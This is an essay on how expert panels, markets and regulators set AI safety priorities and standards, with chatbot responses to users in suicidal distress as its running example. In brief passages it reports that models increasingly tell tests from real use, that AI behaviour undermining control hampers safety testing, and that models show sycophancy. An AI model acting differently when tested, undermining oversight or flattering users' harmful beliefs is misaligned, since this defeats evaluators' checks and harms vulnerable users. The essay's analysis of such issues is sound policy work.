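# The role of expert panels in setting AI safety priorities and product standards

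## What expert panels are and how a concern becomes a product standard

An expert panel is a group of specialists an institution has chosen to give a joint judgement. Members may meet, answer a survey or draft a report together. Medicine and consumer safety have relied on such panels for decades, and governments and companies now also convene them for artificial intelligence (AI).

Expert panels in AI do two different jobs. They do agenda-setting, which means deciding which problems get attention, money and rules first. They also help write product standards, which are written requirements, binding or voluntary, for how a company must build or test a product, or how the product must behave. A panel can succeed at agenda-setting without changing any product, because many decisions must still be made before a shared concern changes what people use.

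### Kinds of panel and their powers

Some panels only assess evidence. The best-known AI example is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park in 2023. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The panel gave technical feedback but did not endorse any policy. The writers had full discretion over the text and made no specific policy recommendations.

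Other panels rank problems. A common method is the Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks and judged who should deal with them. They gave most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task and be built into many products) and to "governance actors", a category that combines governments, regulators and standards bodies, so the result doesn't show which of those three should lead.

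Panels may also advise a regulator. An advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has met to discuss mental-health devices that use generative AI (Moen 2026, *red flags in a mental-health chatbot*). Committees at standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), write technical standards. Other experts help to grade companies' models. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published a comparison of 77 variants of AI systems on 14 behaviours towards simulated users in a mental-health crisis, and more than 30 clinical experts helped to define and validate those behaviours. Some panels work for a single firm. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a standing expert council and a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. More than 170 of the pool's members worked on the changes described in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s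 responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

Expert panels differ in how much power they have, and what they produce is a poor guide to it. The weakest power is to inform, which is all the *International AI Safety Report* can do. An FDA advisory committee can recommend, but the agency remains free to decide otherwise. A stronger panel can start a procedure that officials then have to deal with. The European Union's Scientific Panel can do something similar by issuing a qualified alert, a formal warning to the EU's AI Office that a model may pose a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. The strongest power is to block, which standards committees have in a narrow form because a standard is published only if the members agree on it. They can block only the standard, though, and a company may go on selling the product without one.

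### One concern, from noticed harm to shipped product

Concern about how chatbots handle users in distress has involved litigants, state legislators and at least one chatbot developer. It reached the public largely through lawsuits alleging that minors had harmed themselves or died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes these lawsuits as the background to a wave of US state laws. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations.

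Anybody can notice a harm like this, but finding out how common it is requires access to the conversations, which the company holds. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At the billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), the same share would be about 1.5 million people a week.

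Next, somebody has to make the concern a priority. At OpenAI, the company itself chose to add psychosis, mania and emotional reliance on the chatbot to its existing tests for suicide and self-harm. The clinicians it consulted "validated" these areas of focus, so they confirmed a choice the company had already made. State legislators have also set priorities. By Hanson's count, nearly a dozen states have recently passed laws requiring operators of "companion chatbots" to detect signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm and point users to crisis services.

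Testers cannot check a goal such as "respond well to a person in distress" until it becomes a requirement they can mark as met or missed. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to ideal and undesired behaviour, which it calls taxonomies, and had outside mental-health experts review them. A 2025 California law instead requires operators to keep a protocol for suicidal content, refer users to crisis services and publish the details of the protocol (Skadden, *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*, 2025). From July 2027 operators must also report each year how many referrals they made. The law requires them to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" (California, 2025).

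Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, distinguishes process-based standards, which prescribe procedures, from outcome-based ones, which set a level of performance. California's duties are mostly process-based. An operator could publish a protocol, count its referrals and still run a chatbot that misses indirect signs. Hanson describes a test in which a user wondered about death without mentioning a plan. The chatbot took this for a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources, so a count of referrals would not include the case. The laws also do not define "evidence-based", so operators must work out what it requires, with whatever help they get from experts, until a regulator or court tells them otherwise.

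Then comes the test. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, had licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors write the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Each conversation has its own marking scheme. An AI model drafted most of the schemes, and the clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 of their own. Every criterion *i* has a weight *wᵢ* from 1 to 20, and a reply gets *ℓᵢ* = 1 if it meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The score is the weighted share of criteria met:

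score = Σ *wᵢℓᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Three AI judges decide each criterion by majority vote. The researchers chose the three that agreed most closely with clinicians on a sample of 75 conversations. The best of 25 models scored 88.4%, and the median score was 71.4%. Replies that clinicians had revised to serve as examples of good support scored 98.7%.

Scores on separate dimensions matter more for a standard than totals do. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria on avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% on de-escalation. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one of the steps towards help that the clinicians had specified. Nearly every model here would pass a standard that covered only harmful output, but most would fail one that required reliable de-escalation, so the people who choose the dimensions determine much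 of the result.

OpenAI tests its models against its own taxonomies. On more than 1,000 deliberately hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 complied 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the August version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card sensitive conversations* reports a much larger increase for other mental-health emergencies, from 0.273 to 0.926. These figures are not comparable with the DistressBench scores because the conversations and measures differ.

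A score becomes a standard only when someone sets a pass mark, and in this case nobody with authority over all the companies has set one. OpenAI's announcement reports scores but gives no minimum. None of the state laws that Hanson reviews sets a threshold for ending a conversation. Rein and colleagues want developers to treat de-escalation and referral as requirements for deployment, but their recommendation is not binding.

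Experts could not simply supply the missing number. When clinicians rated replies for OpenAI, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so whether a model clears a mark of, say, 95% would depend partly on which clinicians did the rating. Setting the mark also requires a value judgement that clinical knowledge does not settle, about how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case. A more sensitive detector catches more people at risk, but it also flags more who were only venting and intrudes on their privacy each time.

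With no outside threshold, the company decides whether to release a model. OpenAI retrained its model, checked it again and made the new version the default. It has continued this work, reporting a 39% improvement in safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases for GPT-5.5 Instant, a later default model. Public authorities mostly act after release. State attorneys general enforce the chatbot laws, and private individuals can also sue in California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington. Clinicians helped shape the requirements and tests, but nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that they can hold back a release.

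### Three approaches to setting standards

The rival positions differ over who should make the final decision in this process. In expert-led standard-setting, a panel decides which concerns take priority or what a safe product must do, and companies and officials carry out its decisions. In market-led standard-setting, buyers, insurers and leading firms decide through what they purchase, cover or copy. In regulator-led standard-setting, a public authority decides and can compel the others to comply.

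Research on standards uses a similar division. *Multi-mode standardisation* (Wiegmann, de Vries and Blind, 2017) distinguishes between standards set by committees through cooperation, by markets through competition, and by governments through hierarchy. A committee settles on one solution before it reaches the market, whereas in a market several finished solutions compete, as the VHS and Betamax video formats did. A government can intervene at either stage.

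A committee in this sense differs somewhat from an expert panel. Any interested party may in principle join, and most members come from private firms, so a specialist may be giving a professional judgement, an employer's position, or both. Many disputes about "expert" standards are mainly about this ambiguity.

ISO and its sister body for electrical technology, the IEC, use "standard" only for a document that a recognised body has approved by consensus. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, adopts that narrow meaning and distinguishes it from a broader one that also includes rules from business consortia and other informal groups. The paper adds that an ordinary product such as a shipping container needs nothing more detailed than its standard, while advanced AI needs a further layer of technical specifications, such as particular tests. DistressBench belongs to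 that layer.

Three legal and practical positions come up again and again:

- A **voluntary standard** is one that firms may follow or ignore. It can harden over time. Legislators may cite it in a law, courts may treat it as a measure of reasonable conduct, and public buyers may insist on it.
- A **de facto standard** is a practice that becomes the norm because buyers, insurers or leading firms adopt it, without any law. The mental-health company Spring Health was bidding for this position when it announced that its open test for chatbots, VERA-MH, would "set a new industry standard".
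- A **harmonised standard** is a European technical standard which, once the EU has officially cited it, lets a firm that follows it enjoy a presumption of complying with the law. As the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) explains, firms do not have to use it. They may show compliance in some other way, though Roberts and Ziosi expect the European AI standards to be mandatory in practice.

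Hardly any real system relies on markets, committees or governments alone. Wiegmann and colleagues list dozens of mixed cases. Governments and committees together produced the ISO shipping container and the GSM mobile-phone standard, while markets, committees and governments all shaped the plugs for charging electric cars in Europe. Under the EU's "New Approach" to product law, legislators set the broad aims and leave the technical detail to committees at European standards bodies. Combining these approaches changes how each one works. In cases that Wiegmann and colleagues cite from an earlier study, parties who would otherwise have stayed away joined in because a committee's standard might become compulsory, and agreement became harder or even impossible.

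Roles are just as mixed in the chatbot case. Clinicians write criteria for firms that sell AI, and legislators invoke clinical authority with the phrase "evidence-based". Spring Health (2026), a company with a stake in the market, has put a new part of VERA-MH out for public comment, much as a standards body would. The same psychiatrist might therefore advise a regulator, grade a model and help a company train one in the same year. Experts work on nearly every standard, so a standard is better called "expert-led" only if experts also made the final decision.

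The positions differ on three questions. The first is whether specialists see the risks more accurately than companies, which have the data, or than buyers and insurers, who learn from what goes wrong. The second is who may decide. This is a question of legitimacy, meaning whether people accept a decision as rightly made, whether or not it is correct. Schiff warns that when legislators leave the detail to technical bodies, responsibility moves from people who answer to the public to bodies that are relatively opaque and sometimes captured, meaning they serve those they are supposed to check.

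Companies may ignore a panel's decisions even when the panel is right and deserves to be heard. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who work with AI standards, and heard that some international standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation, were coming into use, but that adoption of most was low because firms had little incentive to follow them.

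## The case for letting experts set the agenda

People who want experts to set the AI safety agenda usually argue in five steps:

1. The risks of advanced AI are technical and new.
2. Buyers and public officials cannot assess them unaided.
3. Specialists can.
4. Specialists with no stake in the outcome will report fairly what they find.
5. The specialists' ranking should therefore come first.

The strength of the conclusion depends on what "come first" means. On a mild reading, companies and governments need only start from the experts' list and give reasons when they depart from it. Singapore's digital minister took roughly this position in *Closing remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*, where she asked people to treat scientific input as "a foundation for more durable, effective governance" and not as a limit on policy. On a stronger reading, the experts' ranking determines what gets done.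 Two international panels that have tried to focus work on AI safety, the *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus, do not make this stronger claim.

### Who knows enough to judge

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* gives good grounds for calling the risks technical and new. As Bengio and colleagues explain, developers train a model towards a mathematical target that captures only part of what they want. Researchers often cannot trace how an input led to an output, and tests before release are a poor guide to behaviour afterwards. In one study the report cites, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests, so a buyer could not have detected the problem by comparing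 scores.

Yet much of the harm is familiar and well understood. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, call the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images "comparatively mature". The field still lacks standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. This is awkward for a panel of researchers to admit, because it leaves much of the problem to companies and legislators. It does take expertise to know that existing methods would have worked, as defenders of expert panels can point out. That shows experts are good at telling solved problems from unsolved ones, but not that the unsolved ones should get attention first.

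The claim that buyers and officials need help is easier to defend. Companies rarely disclose what data they trained a model on, and they know about problems in development that outsiders never hear of. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent scientists cannot simply repeat the work. Officials also struggle to keep up, since the best systems improve from month to month while major laws take years. Better information for buyers wouldn't fully solve the problem, because many of the people AI harms, such as victims of fake intimate images, never bought the product.

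But much of what officials lack is company data rather than expertise. An outside professor has no more access to that data than a civil servant, who may at least be able to demand it by law. The usual reply is that specialists know what to ask for and how to read it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues want secure facilities where third parties can test models without exposing trade secrets. Until such facilities are common, a panel that wants inside knowledge needs members who work at the companies, which makes it harder to claim that the panel has no stake in the outcome.

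It is uncertain whether specialists can assess AI risks. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, support scientific panels but concede that there is no scientific consensus yet on what AI is or what impact it can have. In *What is the Problem with Experts?* (2001), the philosopher Stephen Turner argues that people who know no physics accept the authority of physicists because they have seen what physics can do. Specialists in AI risk have much less to show, and the worst outcomes they warn about have not happened, so the public cannot check their judgement against results. Their forecasts offer a partial check, discussed in a later section.

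The best argument for letting experts set the agenda is that nobody else knows more, and a careful panel can at least say how good the evidence is for each risk. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on AI-generated media and on software vulnerabilities as robust, while the case for some future risks rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", because policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed. A panel cannot remove this dilemma, but it can tell policymakers for which risks it is most severe.

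A panel's assessment also goes out of date quickly. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, used evidence from before December 2025. It concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, although models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use. By July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues described AI behaviour that undermines control as "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". The two statements are compatible, but the first alone would have given readers a weaker sense of urgency. Bengio, the report's chair, has responded by publishing between editions, including a second "Key Update" in November 2025 on risk management and technical safeguards (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*).

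The remaining claim is that specialists without a stake will report fairly. Velasco and colleagues offer the United Nations' committee on atomic radiation as a model. Since 1955 it has assessed the effects of radiation and left others, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, to set standards. Velasco and colleagues credit this separation with keeping the committee neutral for nearly seven decades. The reasoning is that people who will not make the decision have less reason to distort the evidence.

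Few people in AI are disinterested. The steering committee of the 2026 Consensus included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies founded. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei also contributed. Academics have interests too. Singapore convened the meeting "to drive investment" in AI safety research, and many of the people it invited do that research for a living, so they were unlikely to conclude that their field needed less money.

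Supporters of panels can answer that rival interests check one another. A researcher at Google and a researcher at Huawei have little reason to skew a list in the same direction. Rivalry can limit favouritism between firms, but it is no check when all the companies, or all the researchers, want the same thing. The premise should therefore be that panels can disclose their members' stakes and balance some of them, which is a weaker guarantee than having no stakes.

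### How a panel focuses attention

A more practical argument for panels depends less on how much their members know. People who work on AI safety are spread across companies, universities and governments, and a panel gives them a common basis for their work.

One reason to let experts set the agenda is that they can supply precise vocabulary. The first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) includes a glossary that distinguishes "verification" from "validation". Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, while validation means checking whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users, developers or society. Suppose a company specifies that its chatbot must show a helpline number whenever a user types the word "suicide". If the chatbot always does so, it passes verification, but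 it may still fail validation because many people in danger never type the word. Engineers who lack this distinction could argue for a long time about whether the chatbot "works".

Officials at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency behind the Consensus, describe it in *Strengthening global AI Safety* as "a common language for international collaboration". It has not achieved that yet. Song and colleagues offered their definitions only as a guide to their own text, without claiming they were better than anyone else's. Even an important term such as "systemic risks" can have two official meanings. The *International AI Safety Report* uses it for risks from the widespread use of AI across society, including effects on jobs, while EU law ties it to the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues note the difference in a footnote, which an official moving between the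 two documents could easily miss.

A panel also narrows the list of risks to consider. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition leaves these out and concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues say that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including the UN's new scientific panel on AI, can cover the rest. These reasons are sensible, but the group is still setting an agenda, even though it makes no policy recommendations. An official mainly concerned with biased hiring software will now find less help in a report that governments commissioned to inform them.

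### A common reference for parties who distrust each other

Governments and companies that compete over AI have reason to doubt each other's claims about it. A jointly produced document, such as the *International AI Safety Report*, gives them something to cite that no rival wrote alone. The UK government (2025) says that, as host of the Bletchley summit, it commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to produce the report and agreed to supply the secretariat until the project found a long-term home.

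The drafting rules for the first report, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), show how the organisers tried to make it both credible and quick to write. The chair picks the writers and has the final say on scope and wording, but must first try to bring the advisory panel to agreement. Members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules also require openness about contributors' interests and a fair account of where experts disagree. The chair still has ultimate responsibility for the 2026 edition.

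The 195 member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. As Velasco and colleagues note, this secures political support but is slow, and it brings negotiation into the science. No government can veto a sentence in the *International AI Safety Report*, but as a result no government has committed itself to one either. According to a disclaimer in the 2026 edition, the text may not represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any supporting government. A minister can therefore cite the report as the work of many experts, but not as something another country has agreed to.

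How well it works as common ground also depends on who takes part. The 2026 edition lists China among the countries that nominated panel members, but not the United States, whose developers produced almost two-thirds of the notable AI models of 2024. American researchers and companies contributed expertise as writers, advisers and reviewers, but that doesn't tie the US government to the document the way nominating a panel member would.

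The Consensus had a more specific diplomatic purpose. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who helped coordinate the writing, told Euronews (2025) that the Paris AI summit earlier that year had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". Singapore's meeting in April 2025 was partly an attempt to correct that impression. People from the US, China and the EU attended, as did staff from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

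They found common ground by looking for what Song and colleagues call "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that a developer would gain from sharing even with competitors. The model is aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete to sell aircraft but cooperate on safety information. In AI, candidates include methods for evaluating risks and agreed risk thresholds. Both editions leave out research on AI policy, which probably made agreement easier. The agreement therefore covers what scientists should study, which is much less contentious than what companies must do.

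### A research list for funders

Funders can act on a panel's priorities only if somebody writes them down as research problems. For the first Consensus, a committee of eight drafted a synthesis of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and about a dozen existing lists of priorities, including some from AI companies. More than 100 participants then commented in writing and in person over several rounds. The second edition followed a similar process after a meeting in May 2026. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* says an update was needed because capabilities had improved, agents were spreading, misuse was growing, and countries had to cooperate to make the best use of limited resources.

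| | 2025 edition | July 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with participants | 11 | 13 |
| Main research areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
| Societal resilience | One subsection under control | Its own area, covering ecosystem monitoring, incident response and infrastructure for agents |
| Autonomous agents | Within scope, as one kind of general-purpose system | A companion report with ten principles for managing their risks |
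| Help for policymakers | No separate guide | Priorities sorted into seven policy areas |

The table shows that both agents and resilience had been identified as topics before 2026. Song and colleagues had already defined an AI agent as a system that can plan and carry out many-step tasks with little or no human oversight, and had called for research into how society could adapt. The second edition gave both topics higher priority. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues moved resilience up because the growth in misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Research on resilience includes faster repair of software vulnerabilities, shared reporting of incidents, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

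The companion report on agents goes beyond research to cover current practice. One of its ten principles is "least privilege", which in computer security means giving a program only the access its task requires. Another is "interruptibility", the ability to stop an agent while it is running. The report compares leading developers' answers about how they manage these risks with academic work and with rules in the US, China, Singapore and the EU. It found that usable tools already existed for some principles, while methods for handling many agents at once were still a research problem. This part of the Consensus is the closest to a product standard, although nothing in it is binding.

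The second edition also puts more emphasis on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and on checking AI systems that supervise other AI systems. Its section on mental health proposes cautious, staged releases, as in clinical trials, to test how chatbots affect users. It also calls for better ways to detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm a user's harmful beliefs.

As a guide to spending, though, the list has a serious gap because it doesn't rank its entries. The 2026 edition names seven policy areas, each with several priorities, plus five directions that matter in all of them. A foundation with money for one project would learn that DNA screening and tests for sycophancy are both urgent, but not which to fund. The writers also didn't publish how many participants supported each item, so readers can't tell broad agreement from a mere lack of objection. The Delphi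 study of 272 experts at least produced ratings that readers can compare.

### Whether anyone has acted on them

There is little evidence so far that either document has changed what funders, safety institutes or laboratories do. The clearest influence is of one panel on another. Song and colleagues took the basic structure of the Consensus from the *International AI Safety Report*, including its idea of "defence-in-depth", or layering several safeguards in case one fails. The report's 2026 edition in turn cites the Consensus as an outline of research priorities, and IMDA cited that edition as a reason to update the Consensus. These exchanges help to build a shared vocabulary, but they happened among people who already worked together; Bengio chaired one project and helped to lead the other.

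Some initiatives that resemble the Consensus were not responses to it. AI Singapore's *AI RESEARCH-GOVERNANCE* (2025) offered up to S$1.2 million per project for work on themes that included alignment, safety and evaluation, which closely matches the Consensus. AI Singapore announced the call on 15 April 2025, eleven days before the scientists met. The two probably reflect the same national interest in the subject.

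A more recent match is harder to interpret. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Shared incident reporting is one of the five directions that the 2026 Consensus recommends across every policy area, and Singapore had hosted the meeting behind the Consensus five months earlier, so some influence is plausible. But California and the EU had both adopted incident-reporting provisions in 2025, and Wong could have taken the idea from them.

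Laboratories and safety institutes have taken part. The 2026 contributors included staff of the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes and of the EU's AI Office. In the companion report, however, developers told the panel what they already did, so at least some of the influence went from developers to the panel. It would be evidence of uptake if a laboratory changed a test or delayed a release and gave one of the documents as its reason.

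The second edition has been out for only five months, and research budgets change slowly. The first edition sought investment in safety research that would keep pace with commercial development, but a year later Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues reported that investment in capabilities was still outpacing work on safety. A panel can successfully describe what researchers ought to study and still have almost no effect on who pays for it.

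### From knowledge to authority

Even if only the experts understand the risks, and they report them honestly, it does not follow that they should decide.

A company wants to detect users in acute distress. In 1,000,000 chats, 1,000 involve such a person. The detector has two possible settings:

| Chats | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Distress caught | 900 | 700 |
| Distress missed | 100 | 300 |
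| False alarms | 49,950 | 9,990 |
| Share of alarms that are genuine | 1.8% | 6.5% |

Clinicians can estimate every figure in the table, and few other people could. Setting A catches 200 more people in distress, and it raises 39,960 more false alarms. To choose between them, let *m* stand for the harm of missing one case and *f* for the harm of one false alarm. The total harm under A is 100*m* + 49,950*f*, and under B it is 300*m* + 9,990*f*. Setting A is therefore better when

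200*m* > 39,960*f*, or *m* > 199.8*f*

A is the right choice if missing one person in distress is at least about 200 times as bad as wrongly flagging one person. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether it is.

Clinical knowledge does help with part of this. A false alarm does little harm if it only adds a helpline number to the chatbot's reply, which makes A look attractive, but it can do real damage if it sends the police to somebody's home. Clinicians may know how often a helpline message leads a person to get help, and how people react when a machine wrongly treats them as suicidal. But somebody must still weigh the privacy of tens of thousands of people against the safety of 200 others. Two clinicians could agree on every number and still choose different settings without either making a medical mistake.

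In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of scientific advisers to US regulators, Sheila Jasanoff argued that the work cannot be divided neatly, with experts supplying the facts and somebody accountable to the public supplying the values. Advisers and officials negotiate where science ends and policy begins, and the side that draws the line gains power by doing so. In the example, the figure of 1,000 depends on what counts as "acute distress". If clinicians include people who mention hopelessness without any plan to harm themselves, the number rises and so does the apparent case for a sensitive detector. They may have good reasons for the broader definition, but they have put part of the value judgement into the table before any official sees it. A panel also makes a value judgement when it decides which risks are "emerging" and so belong in its report.

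Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, offered advisers a way to handle this in *The Honest Broker* (2007). An "issue advocate" argues for one course of action, a "science arbiter" answers a decision-maker's factual questions, and an "honest broker" sets out the range of options and what each would lead to. Pielke worried most about advisers who advocate while claiming only to report the science. A clinician who said "the evidence requires setting A" would be doing that. An honest broker would present both settings, and would probably add a third that neither side had considered, such as a sensitive detector whose only response is a gentle question. Pielke thought that a varied committee could often do this better than a single scientist. This is a real argument for using panels to widen the choice, but the case for expert leadership depends on panels narrowing it.

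Turner's objection applies even to the honest broker. A democracy relies on citizens being able to judge what they hear, and most citizens cannot judge whether setting A catches 900 people or only 600. An official who chooses between A and B is relying largely on trust to choose between options that the experts wrote. Letting an elected official make the final decision therefore restores less public control than it seems to. Publishing the data and definitions would help, as would inviting a second group of experts to test them, because outsiders who cannot check a figure can still see whether informed people dispute it.

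A legislature could still put clinicians in charge of the setting. Clinicians make similar trade-offs when they decide whether to admit a patient against the patient's wishes, and the legislature might reasonably prefer their judgement to its own or to the company's. Their right to decide would then come from the legislature, which could limit or revoke it.

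## The case for letting the market set standards

In the distress detector example, somebody had to choose between a more and a less sensitive setting. Supporters of market-led standards doubt that one body should make that choice for everyone. A school that buys a chatbot for teenagers may want the more sensitive setting despite its false alarms, while a firm that sells a writing tool to crime novelists may not. If products with either setting are on sale, each buyer can weigh missed cases against false alarms for its own users, and other buyers can learn from the results.

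The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much useful knowledge is local and changes quickly, so no central body can collect it in time. With AI products, a hospital knows which of a chatbot's mistakes its nurses would catch, a bank knows what a wrong payment costs, and an insurer sees claims from hundreds of companies. A committee would hear about some of this, but usually late and in summary.

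Markets can also act before everyone agrees on the text of a rule. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 at the earliest (Allen 2026, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). Meanwhile, insurers began excluding AI losses from ordinary business policies as they came up for renewal. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, this required no legislation or enforcement agency.

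In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) defend private standards as a "second-best" solution. An ideal system would be expert, democratic and fast, but these qualities conflict, so Mueller and Yoo compare private standards with regulation as it works in practice. They concede that private standards are not binding and that industry may capture the process, but they think good design and government support can limit both problems. The standards they favour mostly come from committees that work by consensus, and the market plays its part afterwards, when companies decide whether to adopt them.

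### Purchasing and liability

The simplest form of market pressure is refusing to buy. Many business customers will not sign a software contract until the vendor produces a SOC 2 report, an auditor's account of its security controls, although no general law requires one. AI companies now face similar demands. Lovable, whose tool lets people build software by describing it, obtained a safety certificate for its AI agent in August 2026. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) describes corporate purchasing departments as the target. Governments are also large buyers and could require independent checks in their own contracts without regulating anyone else.

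Liability works through the cost of failure. Suppose a safeguard costs *B* and reduces the yearly chance of an accident from *p₀* to *p₁*. The accident would cause a loss *L*, of which the developer would have to pay a share *s*. On financial grounds alone, the developer should buy the safeguard when

*B* < *s*(*p₀* − *p₁*)*L*

A safeguard that costs $1 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $100 million accident from 3% to 1% is worth having, because it prevents $2 million of expected loss a year. A developer that must pay for the whole accident will buy it. But if a contract limits the developer's payment to $5 million, the safeguard saves the developer only $100,000 a year in expected payments, so the developer will not buy it.

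Such limits are common. Allen reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and that other leading developers offer comparable terms. Several of these developers cover customers against copyright claims. Courts can still impose large costs, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. But a lawsuit can take years, which weakens the claim that courts act faster than committees. Insurers react sooner because they see claims accumulate before judges decide them.

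### Insurance tied to certification

Insurers have set safety conditions before. Allen argues that building owners follow fire codes mainly because they cannot otherwise get fire insurance. Allen also argues that crash ratings from an institute that car insurers founded in 1959 have influenced vehicle design for decades.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wants to do the same for AI agents. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements on matters such as data security and human oversight. For each one, Stan explains, a company needs a written policy, a technical safeguard, a working procedure and quarterly adversarial testing. Certified companies can then seek insurance through Lloyd's of London, and AIUC offers cover of up to $50 million per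 company. In principle, AIUC has a reason to test strictly because it loses money when an agent it has approved fails.

AIUC-1 may be becoming a de facto standard. In October 2026 the AICPA, the main US accountants' body, which also governs SOC 2, announced a joint certification with AIUC (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Other insurers measure performance directly. Munich Re's aiSure policy sets an agreed accuracy or error rate for a particular AI system and pays out if the system does worse.

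Most of the insurance industry is moving the other way. More than 60 US insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, by Allen's count. State regulators have approved over 80% of the requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. One insurer has proposed excluding any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. An exclusion like this gives a company a reason to avoid AI, or leaves it to use AI uninsured, but doesn't set a standard by identifying faults to fix.

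Allen expects better policies to follow, as they did for cyberattacks, where insurers first excluded the risk and later sold separate cover. That took about twenty years, and the result disappointed the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and seldom enforced strict security requirements. Allen replies that those insurers had no good way to inspect customers and no shared data on incidents, and that AI insurers could have both. An author at the research group LawAI also rejects Schwarcz and Wolff's pessimism about AI insurance, but calls for intervention to make it work. Both replies depend on someone other than insurers building part of the system. Even with better data, an insurer that demands less of its customers could still win business from a stricter one.

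### Industry bodies, benchmarks and published comparisons

Companies can also agree on practices among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum compares its member companies' methods of managing risk. Its director, Chris Meserole, said at a 2026 summit panel that some of these practices were ready to become formal standards (Digital Watch, *Setting the Rules*, 2026). On the same panel, Etienne Chaponniere of the chipmaker Qualcomm said that phones have to meet a standard before they go on sale because they can't connect to the network otherwise, while AI products work without a safety standard, so the standard usually comes later.

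The engineering consortium MLCommons released AILuminate, a shared safety benchmark for chatbots, in December 2024. It uses thousands of prompts in 12 hazard categories, including suicide and self-harm, and grades each system from "Poor" to "Excellent". To earn the top grade, a system must give unsafe replies less than 0.1% of the time. The middle grade, "Good", means only that a system does about as well as a reference built from existing open models. A buyer could easily mistake "Good" for a judgement that the system is safe enough.

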